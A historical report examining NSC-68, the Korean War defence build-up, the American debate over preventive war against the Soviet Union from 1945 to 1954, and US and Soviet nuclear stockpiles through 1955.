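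NSC-68 recognised that rearmament could itself be dangerous. In what international relations theorists call a "security dilemma", one state's defensive preparations alarm another and leave both less secure. Nitze consulted outsiders including Oppenheimer and Conant in February and March, and some of them raised versions of this concern. NSC-68 conceded that the Soviet leaders might start a general war while the United States was still building up, but judged this risk smaller than the risk of remaining weak, without estimating either.

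### From what the Soviets could do to what they would do

NSC-68's warning about 1954 depended on the claims that the Soviet Union would be able to deliver a crippling blow and that its leaders might choose to. The paper based the first claim on intelligence estimates and the second mostly on its drafters' reading of Communist ideology, because Soviet behaviour suggested that the leaders would not strike.

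NSC-68 acknowledged that Moscow had so far been careful to avoid a formal breach of the peace, sought the greatest results for the least risk, and probably did not yet think its forces strong enough for a war with the United States. Its conclusions repeated a judgement from NSC 20/4, the policy paper of November 1948, that Soviet leaders probably did not intend deliberate armed action against the United States.

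NSC-68 treated this evidence of caution as a temporary calculation. If the Soviet leaders avoided war only because they did not expect to gain from it, they would attack as soon as they did. The paper stated that nothing in Soviet theory or practice justified predicting that the leaders would hold back if they became convinced that one blow could bring the United States down. This shifted the burden of proof from showing that an attack was likely to showing that it would not happen. It also made the argument almost impossible to test, because aggression was taken to confirm the Soviet design and caution to show only that the time was not yet right.

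The prudent case for reasoning this way is about timing. NSC-68 estimated that a material increase in military power took two to three years in peacetime. A government can change its intentions in weeks, so a planner who waits for proof of hostile intent may act too late. By that estimate, work on a force needed by mid-1954 had to be under way between mid-1951 and mid-1952. Rebuilding West European armies would take longer, because NSC-68 projected that under current programmes they would still be unable to resist effectively in 1960.

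This is a good reason to start early, but it does not show how large the build-up should be. That depends partly on how likely an attack is, which NSC-68 never says. It says only that a decisive first strike "cannot be excluded", and the same is true of many dangers that governments do not spend tens of billions of dollars to prevent.

### Kennan and Bohlen

The government's two leading specialists on the Soviet Union objected to this account of Soviet aims. Charles Bohlen, a diplomat who had served in Moscow and interpreted for Roosevelt and Truman at their meetings with Stalin, thought the Soviet leaders cared most about keeping power at home, then about holding on to their satellites, and only after that about spreading Communism and Soviet control. Kennan agreed that the early drafts exaggerated the Soviet desire to expand.

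Nitze recalled that he changed the wording to follow their order of priorities but never satisfied them. The final text puts power at home first and control of the satellites second, as Bohlen wanted, but the next sentence says that Soviet leaders believed they could secure both only by expanding. This made expansion, Bohlen's third priority, a condition for the first two, which explains why the new wording did not satisfy them. If Bohlen was right, Soviet leaders would avoid a war that put their own rule at risk, and a smaller force might have been enough to deter them. Nitze thought they could never feel safe beside a free society and would keep pressing until someone stopped them.

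This report's only source for Kennan's wider objections is second-hand. Northern Virginia Community College's *Notes on NSC-68*, a set of teaching notes that quotes an encyclopaedia, reports that he thought Stalin feared overextending Soviet power, and that NSC-68 should not have been written because it would make policy rigid, simplistic and militaristic. The criticism fits the advice he had given in January.

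Nitze replied that NSC-68 simply reaffirmed NSC 20/4, which Kennan had guided. The stated aims were almost the same. But NSC 20/4 had warned that excessive armament, as well as inadequate armament, could weaken the United States. NSC-68 repeated that warning, then argued that budgetary considerations should give way to the country's survival. It kept Kennan's goals but relied far more on military means to reach them.

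The disagreement was narrower than it sometimes appears. In *The Bases of Soviet Action*, a memorandum for a later review of the policy, Bohlen wrote that the Western rearmament programmes rested on features of the Soviet system that almost every analyst accepted, such as its heavy armament and its constant effort to increase its military strength. He did not oppose rearmament, but he objected to justifying it by citing a Soviet plan for world domination, which he did not think existed.

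### The missing price

NSC-68 contained no estimate of the build-up's cost. Nitze thought the military budget would have to triple to about $40 billion a year for four or five years. At a 1953 seminar with Acheson, he gave a figure of about $50 billion a year for the whole security effort, not just the armed forces. Military spending in 1950 was about a third of the federal budget, so tripling it would have required roughly as much as the government was then spending on everything.

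Nitze gave two explanations for the omission. In 1953 he said that with such a figure in the paper "we never would have gotten the concurrences". In 1993 he said that Acheson had wanted the government to decide on the right policy first and deal with paying for it separately. Both may be true, but the 1953 explanation fits better with Johnson's limit and with officers who could not imagine $5 billion more. It also means that some of those who signed the report may not have known how large a programme they were endorsing.

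NSC-68 argued at length that the country could afford a large programme. It put American output in 1949 at $250 billion and Soviet output at $65 billion. The Soviet Union spent 13.8 per cent of its output on defence and the United States 6.5 per cent. American consumer spending, adjusted for prices, had risen by about a fifth between 1939 and 1944, even as the war effort absorbed enormous resources. With 4.75 million people unemployed in March 1950, NSC-68 held that the economy could again produce more for both consumers and defence. Leon Keyserling, the acting chairman of the president's Council of Economic Advisers, told Nitze that the economy could sustain a $40 billion defence budget if the government raised taxes and controlled scarce materials, though he would have preferred to spend the money on civilian programmes.

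These figures also weaken the drafters' picture of a country falling behind. The United States was spending about $16 billion a year on defence and the Soviet Union about $9 billion, by the drafters' own percentages. They replied that the Soviet Union got more fighting value for each dollar because its soldiers and civilians lived poorly, and that it used about twice as much steel for military purposes. Both points have some force, but they also show how much the drafters' alarm depended on comparisons that were hard to make between two very different economies.

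### Truman waits

Truman received the report on 7 April and sent it to the National Security Council on 12 April, asking for a clearer account of the programmes it involved and their probable cost. *The Blueprint for Cold War Defense* (Air & Space Forces Magazine, 2000), by an Air Force historian, quotes him as saying that he would not "buy a pig in a poke". He had good reason to hesitate, since the report asked him to approve a policy without stating its cost, and its drafters knew that it would cost about three times what he wanted to spend. During the 1948 election campaign he had talked of cutting the military budget to between $5 billion and $7 billion.

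Truman's budget officials gave him further reasons for doubt, as they thought NSC-68 exaggerated the Soviet threat and oversimplified the problem by focusing on military solutions. Truman also asked the Council of Economic Advisers to review the report, and he still wanted better cost estimates when the Korean War began.

Some officials and members of Congress were already pressing for more military spending. Symington, the Secretary of the Air Force, had warned Johnson in late 1949 that the Soviet bomb meant "the US is no longer secure". He welcomed NSC-68 but left his post in April because he did not want to be responsible for an underfunded air force. That month Johnson himself asked Congress for another $300 million for aircraft. In May the House of Representatives added more than $383 million to the military budget for fiscal year 1951, and a Senate subcommittee later proposed raising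 the total from $13 billion to $15.6 billion. Even the subcommittee's figure was only a fifth more than the original budget and far below what Nitze had in mind.

### Korea

On 25 June North Korean forces invaded South Korea, and Truman decided within days to send American troops. The attack seemed to bear out part of NSC-68, which had warned of piecemeal aggression against places the United States could not defend locally. Nitze had named Korea in February as a likely point of pressure. Truman compared the invasion to the 1930s, when each failure of the democracies to act had encouraged aggressors to continue. But a local attack by a Soviet ally was not evidence that Moscow would launch a surprise atomic attack on the United States in 1954.

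During the summer, before he approved the report, Truman requested another $10 billion for the armed forces and $4 billion in military aid, mostly for members of the North Atlantic Treaty. The Army's authorised strength rose from 630,000 to 834,000, and the Air Force was to grow from 48 wings to 58. In September Truman committed to sending more troops to Europe, and Johnson, who was associated with low military budgets, lost his job.

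The National Security Resources Board's *Comments on NSC/68 Programs* listed tentative costs to 1957 from military and civilian agencies. On 22 August, senior officials were still discussing what "utmost urgency" should mean for the size and timing of the programme (State Department, 1950). On 30 September, two weeks after the American landing at Inchon had turned the war in Korea, Truman approved NSC-68's conclusions as policy for the next four or five years but postponed a decision on the detailed programmes and their cost.

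The Chinese attack in late November ended the delay. American and allied forces retreated from the Chinese border, and the Joint Chiefs and George Marshall, the new Secretary of Defense, concluded that the United States should complete the build-up by 1952 instead of 1954. *Memorandum by the Deputy Director of the Policy Planning Staff* (Butler, 1950), written for the council's meeting of 14 December, described the period of greatest danger as lying directly ahead. The target date changed because the United States was losing a war to a country that had no atomic weapons, not because of a new count of Soviet bombs. Truman approved the revised programme on the day of the meeting and declared a national emergency on 16 December.

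The budget figures show how much the war changed.

| Defence budget | Amount |
|---|---|
| Appropriated for fiscal year 1950 | $14.2 billion |
| Administration's budget for fiscal year 1951 before the war | about $13 billion |
| Senate subcommittee's proposal for 1951, spring 1950 | $15.6 billion |
| Truman's extra request, summer 1950 | $10 billion |
| Truman's extra request, December 1950 | $16.8 billion |
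| Total appropriated for fiscal year 1951 | $47.3 billion |
| Appropriated for fiscal year 1952 | $59.9 billion |

The amounts come from Air & Space Forces Magazine and Nitze's biography. Drew puts the 1951 total slightly higher, at $48.2 billion. The original budget and the two large requests add up to about $40 billion, and further supplementary appropriations account for the rest. By either total, Congress provided more than three times what the administration had planned before the war, and more than Nitze's unwritten estimate.

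The Air Force historian thinks that without Korea Truman would probably have accepted some increase based on NSC-68, but nothing like the one that followed. In the spring of 1950 even the more generous members of Congress were thinking of only $2 billion or $3 billion more, which supports his view. However, the fighting in Korea does not fully explain the size of the increase. Nitze recalled that most of the extra spending went on enlarging American conventional forces and improving their training and readiness. The directive of 30 September also covered stronger atomic forces and help for European allies. The invasion made the money available, and NSC-68 gave officials a reason to spend much of it on preparing for a wider conflict with the Soviet Union.

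## The case for preventive war and why it was rejected, 1945–1954

NSC-68, written by Nitze and his colleagues, devoted about a page to preventive war with the Soviet Union before dismissing it. They were answering an argument that American officers had raised since 1945 and that Bertrand Russell, the British philosopher, had come close to making in public. In August 1950, four months after Truman received NSC-68, his Secretary of the Navy proposed preventive war in a speech. At the end of 1954, President Eisenhower's planners still thought they needed to write a sentence ruling it out.

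### The argument

Preventive war means starting a war now because the balance of power is likely to get worse. Its American advocates reasoned that the United States would never again be as far ahead of the Soviet Union. Every year would bring more Soviet bombs, and a later war would destroy American cities as well as Soviet ones. If war was coming anyway, they argued, it was better to fight while only the United States could do that much damage.

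Building more American bombs did not answer this argument. Time's *Background For War* (1950), a survey of the cases for and against, predicted that the United States would keep outproducing the Soviet Union but that its effective superiority would still shrink. Time had observed in August 1945 that 500 bombs would be as decisive as 50,000. Once the Soviets had a couple of hundred, they could wreck the centres of American industry, which was the country's greatest advantage in a long war.

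A simple comparison shows what the advocates had to believe. Let L_now be the harm from a war fought now, L_later the harm from a war fought later, and p the chance that the later war happens if the United States waits. On average, waiting costs p × L_later. War now is the less harmful choice only if

L_now < p × L_later, or p > L_now / L_later.

If a later war would be four times as destructive as a preventive one, preventive war reduces the expected destruction only if the chance of the later war exceeds one in four. Its advocates therefore had to show that an early war would be much less destructive than a later one and that winning it would remove the danger for good, but not that a later war was inevitable. The comparison leaves out the moral difference between starting a war and suffering one.

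In a pre-emptive attack, the attacker believes that an enemy attack is imminent and tries to strike first. The case for it rests on evidence of preparations, such as bombers moving to forward bases, while the case for preventive war needs only a forecast.

Critics accused some people of wanting preventive war when they were proposing threats backed by the atomic monopoly. In October 1948 Winston Churchill, then leader of the opposition in Britain, urged the West to press Moscow for a settlement while only the West had the bomb. He thought this was the most likely way to get one without bloodshed. If such a threat works, there is no war, but whoever makes it has to decide what to do if the other side refuses.

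### Officers who wanted to strike first

In a January 1946 memorandum, General Groves wrote that a truly realistic United States would not let any country outside its firm alliances make or own atomic weapons, and would destroy such a country's capacity to make them before the threat became serious. He conceded that the United States did not appear to be that realistic. He also believed that a Soviet bomb was many years away, so he had little reason to press for immediate action.

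Ideas about air power also led other officers towards preventive war. They reasoned that no defence could stop every bomber, so the surest protection was to destroy enemy bombers on the ground, along with their bases. Gentile (2000), in *Planning for Preventive War, 1945–1950*, finds this reasoning in all three services. Lieutenant General Albert Wedemeyer, the Army's director of plans, warned in January 1947 that the Soviet Union would have atomic weapons within a few years and could inflict a catastrophic defeat by surprise. Admiral Ralph Ofstie, who had advised on the 1946 atomic tests at Bikini atoll, argued in a secret memorandum for a preventive war fought largely with atomic bombs. He also hinted there at a pre-emptive surprise attack with germ weapons if there was evidence that the Soviets meant to use theirs.

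The most persistent of these officers was General Orvil Anderson of the Air Force. An official report on the bombing of Japan, written mainly by Anderson, redefined aggression so that an enemy committed an act of war "when that enemy builds a military force intended for our eventual destruction". Under this definition, destroying that force before it could be used counted as defence. From 1947 Anderson taught the same doctrine as commandant of the Air War College, the school for senior Air Force officers. In 1948 Colonel Matthew Deichelmann argued in the service's professional journal that the public needed educating so that the government would have the power to act first.

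Anderson's definition would have made almost any rearmament an act of war. The United States was building a bomber force to destroy Soviet industry, so the Soviet Union could have used the same definition to justify an attack. Gentile notes that many officers expected it to reason this way and open a war with a surprise attack on American cities. They saw this as another reason to be ready to strike first.

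In December 1947 a proposal of this sort went to Truman. The board that evaluated the Bikini tests, led by Karl Compton, the president of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, recommended that the country revise its "traditional attitudes toward what constitutes acts of aggression". It said American forces had to be ready to attack before a potential enemy could inflict significant damage. The Joint Chiefs agreed that Truman should consider the change, bracketed the relevant paragraphs and told him that the decision was political and his to make. Forrestal, the Secretary of Defense, wrote in a covering letter that the paragraphs would require a law defining aggression and "incipient attack". The law would make it the president's duty, after consulting the Cabinet, to order atomic retaliation to prevent or hinder an atomic attack.

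Gentile interprets Forrestal's letter as an implicit acceptance of preventive war. The letter also supports a narrower reading, because Forrestal tied the president's duty to an "incipient" attack, one that was already beginning. The law would have authorised pre-emption if "incipient" meant Soviet crews loading bombs, but preventive war if it meant Soviet engineers finishing a reactor, as Anderson's definition implied. No such law followed, and in 1947 the United States had thirteen bombs with which to fight a preventive war.

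### Russell's ultimatum and von Neumann's retort

Russell proposed an ultimatum. He believed only a world government with a monopoly of force could prevent atomic war, and that a group of nations led by the United States should set one up and press the Soviet Union to join. In October 1945 he listed the conditions for going to war with a state that refused. Peaceful persuasion had to have failed, the war had to be winnable without exhausting the victors, the world government had to be democratic, and its aim had to be a system in which wars were less likely.

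Perkins (1994), in *Bertrand Russell and Preventive War*, examines more than a dozen of Russell's public statements from 1945 to 1948 and finds that none called for unconditional war. In a letter of 1 September 1945, Russell wrote that only an American war on Russia within two years could save the world, but that he "should not dream of advocating" it. The policy he did advocate was conditional on a Soviet refusal, which he came to think more and more likely over three years.

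| Date | Where Russell wrote or spoke | The Soviet response he expected |
|---|---|---|
| October 1945 | magazine article | perhaps hesitation, then agreement |
| November 1945 | House of Lords | agreement without a threat, if someone put the case convincingly |
| December 1947 | Royal Empire Society | probably agreement, under threat of war |
| March 1948 | magazine article | "no opinion" |
| May 1948 | private letter to Walter Marseille | no surrender without war |

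Perkins argues that threatening war when you expect the threat to work is morally different from threatening it when you expect the threat to fail. The distinction is sound, but Russell's earlier position still risked war. He said in 1959 that "you can't threaten unless you're prepared to have your bluff called". Someone who issues an ultimatum with a three in ten chance of refusal accepts a three in ten chance of starting a war. Russell's 1945 article was also blunter than Perkins suggests. *Did Russell Advocate Preventive Atomic War Against the USSR?*, a later study that also treats his policy as a conditional threat, quotes him as writing that if the Soviets refused, "A casus belli would not be difficult to find."

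The same study compares Russell with Albert Einstein, who also wanted a world government. Einstein would have invited the Soviet Union to join and, if it declined, gone ahead without it and kept trying to bring it in. Russell thought such patience had failed against Hitler. He had supported appeasement in the 1930s and later regarded that as a mistake.

Russell's military forecast was much too optimistic. In a speech published in January 1948, he suggested that if the West forced the issue within a year or two, the war might be short enough to avoid "utter ruin". The Harmon committee, which had access to the secret plans, concluded in 1949 that an atomic offensive would not make the Soviet Union surrender. Russell could not have known how few bombs there were, because Truman kept the number even from his own planners.

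People argued for years over what Russell had said. After he spoke at Westminster School in London in November 1948, newspapers reported that he had urged immediate war. He had told his audience that unless Soviet policy changed, the choice was between war before the Soviets had the bomb, war afterwards and submission, and had made clear that he preferred the first. He denied wanting immediate war and in 1953 called the reports slanderous. In 1954 Marseille published the letter of May 1948, in which Russell had also written that communism "must be wiped out". Perkins suspects that embarrassment over the letter led Russell to obscure the record. The later study attributes his mistakes to a confused memory.

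John von Neumann, the Hungarian-born mathematician who helped to found game theory and worked on both the atomic and the hydrogen bomb, had no interest in an ultimatum. Life magazine reported after his death in 1957 that he had thought war with Russia was only a question of when, and that when others talked of bombing the Russians tomorrow, he asked why not today. In the comparison above, he set p, the probability of war, close to one. If war is certain and grows more destructive every month, there is nothing to gain by waiting. His argument was weak because it assumed war was certain, and his skill in mathematics gave him no special knowledge of what Stalin would do.

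### The reply in NSC-68

NSC 68, drafted under Paul Nitze, described the case for preventive war fairly. Advocates held that the Soviet Union was already at war with the West and was holding back its full military force only because using it was not yet expedient. Some added that the democracies would never mobilise without the shock of war. NSC 68 called this "a powerful argument in the light of history" and said that the free world had to prove it wrong. The United States went some way towards doing so when it tripled its military budget without going to war with the Soviet Union, but it still took the shock of the war in Korea.

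On practical grounds, they doubted, as the Harmon committee had, that atomic bombing would make the Soviet government give in or stop its army. They expected a long war in which Western Europe would lose its free institutions and much of its power to recover. A war in 1950 would therefore have been enormously destructive, mostly for America's allies, which undermined the advocates' comparison.

NSC 68 also argued that winning might not remove the danger. If the conflict was between two ideas of how to govern, military victory would settle it only partly and perhaps only for a time, and something like the Soviet system might soon return. This argument fit poorly with the paper's description of Soviet power as the greatest threat the country had faced, because a defeated Soviet Union without an army or atomic plants would have been much less dangerous whatever its people believed. The paper's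 argument about the peace that would follow was stronger. It predicted that many people, especially in Western Europe, would doubt that the war had been just, and that this would make it hard to build a stable order.

NSC-68 also made a moral objection, that a surprise attack would be repugnant to many Americans. It expected the public to rally to the war effort but argued that responsibility for starting the war would be "morally corrosive". It cited no opinion polls for this. Elsewhere it argued that a free society could resort to force only when the need was clear to the overwhelming majority, and a sudden attack leaves no time to find out whether it is. NSC-68 admitted that such considerations could not be measured but held that they were "no less weighty" for that.

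NSC-68 rejected preventive war but accepted pre-emption. Its one exception was for an attack that was demonstrably a counter-blow to one "on its way or about to be delivered", and it said American forces should be alert enough to strike, if possible, before the Soviet blow landed. The exception would have been difficult to apply, because American intelligence, which had misjudged the date of the first Soviet bomb by almost four years, would have needed to recognise preparations for an attack within days or hours.

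They ruled out a Russell-style ultimatum in a single clause, stating that the United States was "not prepared to threaten the use of our present atomic superiority" to force the Soviet Union into agreements. They did not explain why, but the reason may be in the same paragraphs, where they warned that weakness on the ground was pushing the West towards a dangerous policy of bluff.

The practical objection to preventive war was temporary. NSC-68 described American offensive power as "now" limited to atomic attack, and the programme it recommended was meant to change that. If the West became able to hold the Soviet army in Germany, it would lose its best practical reason for not attacking first, though the moral reasons would remain.

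NSC 68 also predicted that if the United States retreated into isolation and watched the Soviet Union take over Europe and Asia, many Americans would come to favour a surprise attack as a desperate way to reverse the balance of power. It presented the build-up partly as a way to avoid that temptation.

### Matthews, Anderson and Truman's broadcast

By late August 1950 North Korean forces had driven the American and South Korean armies into a corner around the port of Pusan. On 25 August Francis Matthews, the Secretary of the Navy, spoke at the Boston Navy Yard. Matthews was a lawyer and businessman from Omaha with little experience of the Navy or foreign policy. He said the country should declare a world at peace its objective and accept "even the price of instituting a war to compel cooperation for peace". This, he said, would make Americans the first aggressors for peace.

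Some later accounts combine these phrases. Time, for example, describes him as proposing to institute "a war of aggression for peace". Matthews's wording was closer to Russell's ultimatum than to Anderson's first strike, because the aim of his war was to compel other countries to cooperate. He did not explain what cooperation would involve or how long they would have to agree. But few listeners were likely to dwell on the difference between an ultimatum and a first strike when a member of the administration had publicly recommended that the United States start a war.

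The State Department disowned the speech the next day, saying that it had not cleared the text, that Matthews's views were not American policy, and that the United States did not favour starting a war of any kind. The speech came at a bad time, because the Soviet delegate was using his turn as president of the United Nations Security Council to accuse the United States of aggression in Korea. On the day of the State Department's announcement, Truman also ordered General Douglas MacArthur, the commander in Korea, to withdraw a public message calling for a stronger American hold on Formosa.

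Some people suspected that Matthews had spoken for others. Hanson Baldwin, the military correspondent of the New York Times, reported on 1 September that Louis Johnson, the Secretary of Defense, had been arguing privately in Washington for preventive war. Johnson's removal later that month had more to do with the budget.

Anderson then gave an interview to a newspaper in Montgomery, Alabama, where the Air War College was based. He said that, given the order, "I can break up Russia's five A-bomb nests in a week", and thought he could justify it to Christ. General Vandenberg, the Air Force chief of staff, suspended him on 1 September. Gentile explains that Anderson had openly challenged containment and frightened the public. He had taught the same doctrine to senior officers for three years without losing his command, so his offence seems to have been saying it to a reporter a week after Matthews's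 speech.

That evening Truman addressed the country by radio and television about Korea. "We do not believe in aggressive or preventive war," he said, and he called such war a weapon of dictators. He also announced plans to enlarge the armed forces from about one and a half million people to nearly three million. He later wrote in his memoirs, "You don't 'prevent' anything by war except peace."

Anderson never got his command back and retired at the end of the year, while Matthews kept his post until the summer of 1951, when Truman sent him to Dublin as ambassador. Bernard Brodie, a leading civilian writer on nuclear strategy, consoled Anderson by writing that the affair had put his view before the country more forcefully than he could have done himself. Brodie was partly right. Time magazine reported that Truman had silenced official discussion but that ordinary Americans were still talking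 about preventive war.

The magazine answered Anderson on practical grounds. It argued that by "nests" he must have meant the factories, and that destroying them would not touch the bombs already made and hidden. It guessed that there were between 10 and 60 of these, enough for dreadful retaliation. The Soviet army would meanwhile occupy Western Europe, which would be worth more to Moscow than everything the Americans could bomb. The bombing would not hurt the Soviet army much unless large-scale fighting forced it to use up its stores of fuel and ammunition, and the West had no army in Europe that could do that.

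Later evidence weakens the first half of this answer. The Soviet Union had about five bombs in 1950, by the modern count cited earlier, and its bombers could reach the United States only on one-way flights. Retaliation against American cities would probably have been small, so the advocates had a better case on this point than their critics knew. The second half is still convincing, because the Soviet army could have moved west even if the atomic plants had been destroyed. To keep Anderson's promise, the Air Force would also have had to find those plants, and a year earlier American intelligence had not known that the main Soviet reactor was running.

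### The idea under Eisenhower

When Dwight Eisenhower became president in January 1953, the United States had many more bombs than in 1950, had tested a hydrogen device and was rebuilding its army. The Soviet Union was catching up, and it tested its own thermonuclear device in August 1953, only nine months after the American test.

In the spring of 1953 a committee under James Doolittle, a retired Air Force general, proposed giving the Soviet Union a limited time, which histories put at two years, to come to terms, and going to war if it did not. *Preempt or Prevent*, Gilbert's radio commentary based on Richard Rhodes's history of the hydrogen bomb, describes this as one of the moments when Washington considered attacking first. The proposal added a deadline to Russell's policy and had the same difficulty, since the Soviet government had never shown any sign of accepting terms under threat.

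In Project Solarium, Eisenhower's main review of strategy in the summer of 1953, three teams each argued for one policy towards the Soviet Union, and none argued for starting a war. Even a relatively aggressive summary from that July, published in the State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1952–1954, National Security Affairs*, proposed shrinking the area under Soviet control in stages and "without undue risk of war". It added that the threat of war should not inhibit American action, so the planners accepted some risk of a war that advocates of preventive war would have started deliberately.

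Eisenhower raised the question of preventive war in a memorandum to his Secretary of State, John Foster Dulles, on 8 September 1953. He feared that the cost of indefinitely keeping enough hydrogen bombs to deter the Soviet Union would eventually drive the country either to war or to some form of dictatorship. In that case, he wrote, Americans would have to ask whether their duty to future generations required them "to initiate war at the most propitious moment that we could designate".

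Eisenhower was describing where an endless arms race might lead, in a discussion of how to explain the danger to the public and whether some agreement could reduce it. The last words of the passage sound like advocacy when quoted alone, but he ordered no plan and set no date. He did treat preventive war as a choice that a responsible president might someday face, which Truman had refused to do in public or in his memoirs.

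In the spring of 1954, the Advance Study Group, which worked for the Joint Chiefs, suggested that the United States consider deliberately bringing on a war with the Soviet Union in the near future, before Soviet hydrogen bombs became a real menace. General Matthew Ridgway, the Army's chief of staff, objected that this was contrary to American principles. That August, Eisenhower told reporters that he would not listen seriously to anyone who proposed preventive war.

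The formal rejection came in a draft of basic security policy that the council discussed on 21 December 1954 (National Security Council, 1954). The draft plainly stated the advocates' premise that within about five years the Soviet Union would almost certainly be able to strike a crippling blow at the United States. It added that only mutually acceptable agreements or large-scale military action could stop the growth of Soviet nuclear forces. But it ruled out starting such action as "not an acceptable course either to the U.S. or its major allies". A later paragraph committed the country and its allies to "reject the concept of preventive war", along with any attempt to provoke the other side into starting a war. Eisenhower approved the paper as NSC 5501 in January 1955, and it kept that sentence.

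The planners had also changed their view of what the Soviets would do with a larger arsenal. NSC-68 had warned that Soviet leaders might be tempted to attack once they thought one blow could succeed. The 1954 draft held that being able to cripple the United States almost certainly would not tempt them into general war, unless they believed they could destroy the American bombers before these took off. The United States could therefore protect itself by protecting its bombers. This weakened the case for preventive war more than any moral argument did, because a stronger Soviet Union would not necessarily make war more likely.

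The draft contained a passage in square brackets, the usual mark for wording still in dispute. Under this passage, the United States would have given up provocative actions if they reduced domestic support for using force later. The passage also warned that if the Communist leaders concluded that the United States was bent on war, they might start one themselves at a moment of their choosing. Agencies could therefore accept a ban on preventive war and still disagree about how hard to press the Soviet Union.

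### How near it came to policy

Historians disagree about how seriously to take the talk of preventive war. *Historical Trends on Preemption*, a study the Pentagon released, argues that the idea never got a serious hearing, chiefly because Americans had a strong moral aversion to starting wars, though it also gives some weight to Kennan's view that Stalin was less adventurous than Hitler. Marc Trachtenberg took the idea more seriously in his article "A 'Wasting Asset'" (1988–89), whose title refers to atomic superiority as an advantage that would run out. He argued that between 1949 and 1954 the prospect of losing it weighed on top officials and affected how much risk they would run. He treated Eisenhower's memorandum and the Advance Study Group's proposal as part of that pattern.

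The idea of preventive war reached the highest levels of government, in Forrestal's letter of 1947, NSC-68 and Eisenhower's memorandum. But neither Truman nor Eisenhower asked for a plan to start a war, and both administrations rejected preventive war in writing. Perkins reads too much into secret war plans such as Broiler and Trojan in asserting that they show the Defense Department advocating preventive war. The plans set out how to fight a war once it had begun. They opened with an atomic offensive, so they could also have been used for a surprise attack, but that would have required a decision that neither president came near to making.

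Trachtenberg is more convincing on the indirect effects. Fear of a closing window helped to justify the hydrogen bomb and the target date of 1954, and it shaped the timetable for diplomacy. A summary of existing policy from autumn 1954, in the State Department's published record, called on the United States to prepare to meet the Soviet threat firmly and to negotiate, under proper safeguards, before both sides had plenty of atomic weapons. Officials who had rejected preventive war were still trying to use the narrowing lead while they had it.

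The choice of starting date affects what appears to have caused the debate over preventive war. Trachtenberg's study begins in 1949, while *War for Peace* (Buhite and Hamel, 1990) covers 1945 to 1955. The longer span fits the evidence better, because Groves's memorandum, the Bikini board's report, Anderson's lectures and all of Russell's ultimatums came before the Soviet test. The idea therefore predated the loss of the monopoly. That loss removed the option of a war in which only one side had atomic bombs and, with Korea, brought the argument out of secret papers and into newspapers.

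The Soviet Union's collapse does not settle who was right about preventive war. VPM's *Book Excerpt* (2006), from a book called *Ethical Realism*, argues that the preventive-war school has been demolished, because the Soviet Union was weaker than it seemed and eventually collapsed. That outcome proves von Neumann wrong that war was certain, but it does not show how likely war was in 1950, since a country can run a serious risk for forty years and be lucky. The better case against the advocates relies only on what officials knew then, that they would probably lose Western Europe in a war in 1950.

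It is harder to judge whether moral aversion alone would have stopped the United States, because there was always a practical objection too. In 1947 it had too few bombs, and in 1950 it could not defend its allies. By 1954 it had far more bombs and a stronger army in Europe, and the practical case against attacking was in some respects weaker than in 1950. But Soviet bombs could by then do serious damage to American cities and much worse to European ones. The planners who called preventive war unacceptable that December did not record which of these reasons had decided them.

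## What the build-up produced by 1955

When Eisenhower's planners ruled out preventive war in December 1954, the United States had about 1,700 nuclear weapons, ten times as many as in the year of the first Soviet test. The Soviet Union had about 150. Both countries had exploded bombs that drew part of their energy from fusion, but only the United States had a design whose power could be increased almost without limit, and the Soviet Union had one too within another year.

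### Stockpiles, bombers and budgets

The American figures below are the Department of Energy's official ones. The Soviet figures come from *Global Nuclear Stockpiles, 1945-2009*, a table on the website of CNDP, an Indian disarmament group, and match the estimates by Norris and Kristensen.

| Year | American weapons | Combined American yield (megatons) | Soviet weapons (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
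| 1949 | 170 | 4 | 1 |
| 1950 | 299 | 10 | 5 |
| 1951 | 438 | 35 | 25 |
| 1952 | 841 | 50 | 50 |
| 1953 | 1,169 | 73 | 120 |
| 1954 | 1,703 | 339 | 150 |
| 1955 | 2,422 | 2,880 | 200 |

The American lead in number of weapons fell from about 60 to 1 in 1950 to 10 to 1 in 1953, then rose to 12 to 1 by 1955. The explosive power of the American stockpile grew much faster than the number of weapons in it. The average yield rose from about 25 kilotons (thousands of tons of TNT) in 1949 to about 1.2 megatons in 1955, when hydrogen bombs were entering the stockpile. The AEC was also replacing its older fission bombs. From 1950 to 1952 it built 1,192 weapons and retired 521 for conversion, modification or disposal.

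The Korean War brought much of the money for the new production. Ojserkis's doctoral thesis, *The United States & the Beginning of the Cold War Arms Race*, reports that Truman approved more than $3.5 billion of extra spending on nuclear production in the first year of the war. A uranium enrichment plant at Paducah, Kentucky, cost $500 million, and the Savannah River works in South Carolina cost $1.2 billion. Building the two took 34 per cent of a year's American output of stainless steel and 11 per cent of a year's output of nickel.

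At the end of 1950 the Strategic Air Command had 38 B-36s, the only American bombers that planners thought had enough range to attack deep inside the Soviet Union. By the end of 1953 it had 185 B-36s and 329 of the new B-47 jets, which flew faster but not as far. Its personnel doubled in those three years to about 171,000. In 1950 all 16 of its permanent bases were in the United States, but by the end of 1952 it was using 30 bases at home and 11 abroad.

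Soviet bombers developed more slowly. The Soviet air force depended on the Tu-4 until the Tu-16 and the Tu-95 entered service, which Ojserkis dates to 1955 at the latest. Only the Tu-95 had intercontinental range.

The American defence budget tripled between 1950 and 1953, according to Holloway, and Eisenhower thought it was damaging the economy. In October 1953 he adopted the "New Look" policy, which aimed to save money by relying more on nuclear weapons. The savings were modest. His administration's first programme cut only about 250,000 people from armed forces of 3.5 million, and the four extra divisions Truman sent to Europe stayed there throughout Eisenhower's presidency.

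NSC-68 had called for larger conventional forces so that the United States could depend less on the bomb. By 1954 the country had those forces, but Eisenhower had also authorised the Joint Chiefs to plan on using nuclear weapons wherever they would be useful.

### How the Super became possible

In January 1950 the only serious design for the Super was the long cylinder of liquid deuterium that the GAC had described. Calculations that year showed it would almost certainly fail. Stanislaw Ulam, a Polish-born mathematician at Los Alamos, and his colleagues found that igniting the fuel would take far more tritium than Teller had assumed, and that the burning would probably die out partway along the cylinder because the fuel lost heat too quickly.

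*The secret of the Soviet hydrogen bomb* (Wellerstein and Geist, 2017) describes how Ulam and Teller found a different approach in the spring of 1951. Ulam suggested using one fission bomb to compress a separate mass of fuel before igniting it. Teller then proposed compressing it with the radiation from the fission bomb instead of the shock. The fission bomb and the fusion fuel sit apart inside a heavy casing, which holds the radiation in long enough for it to squeeze the fuel from all sides.

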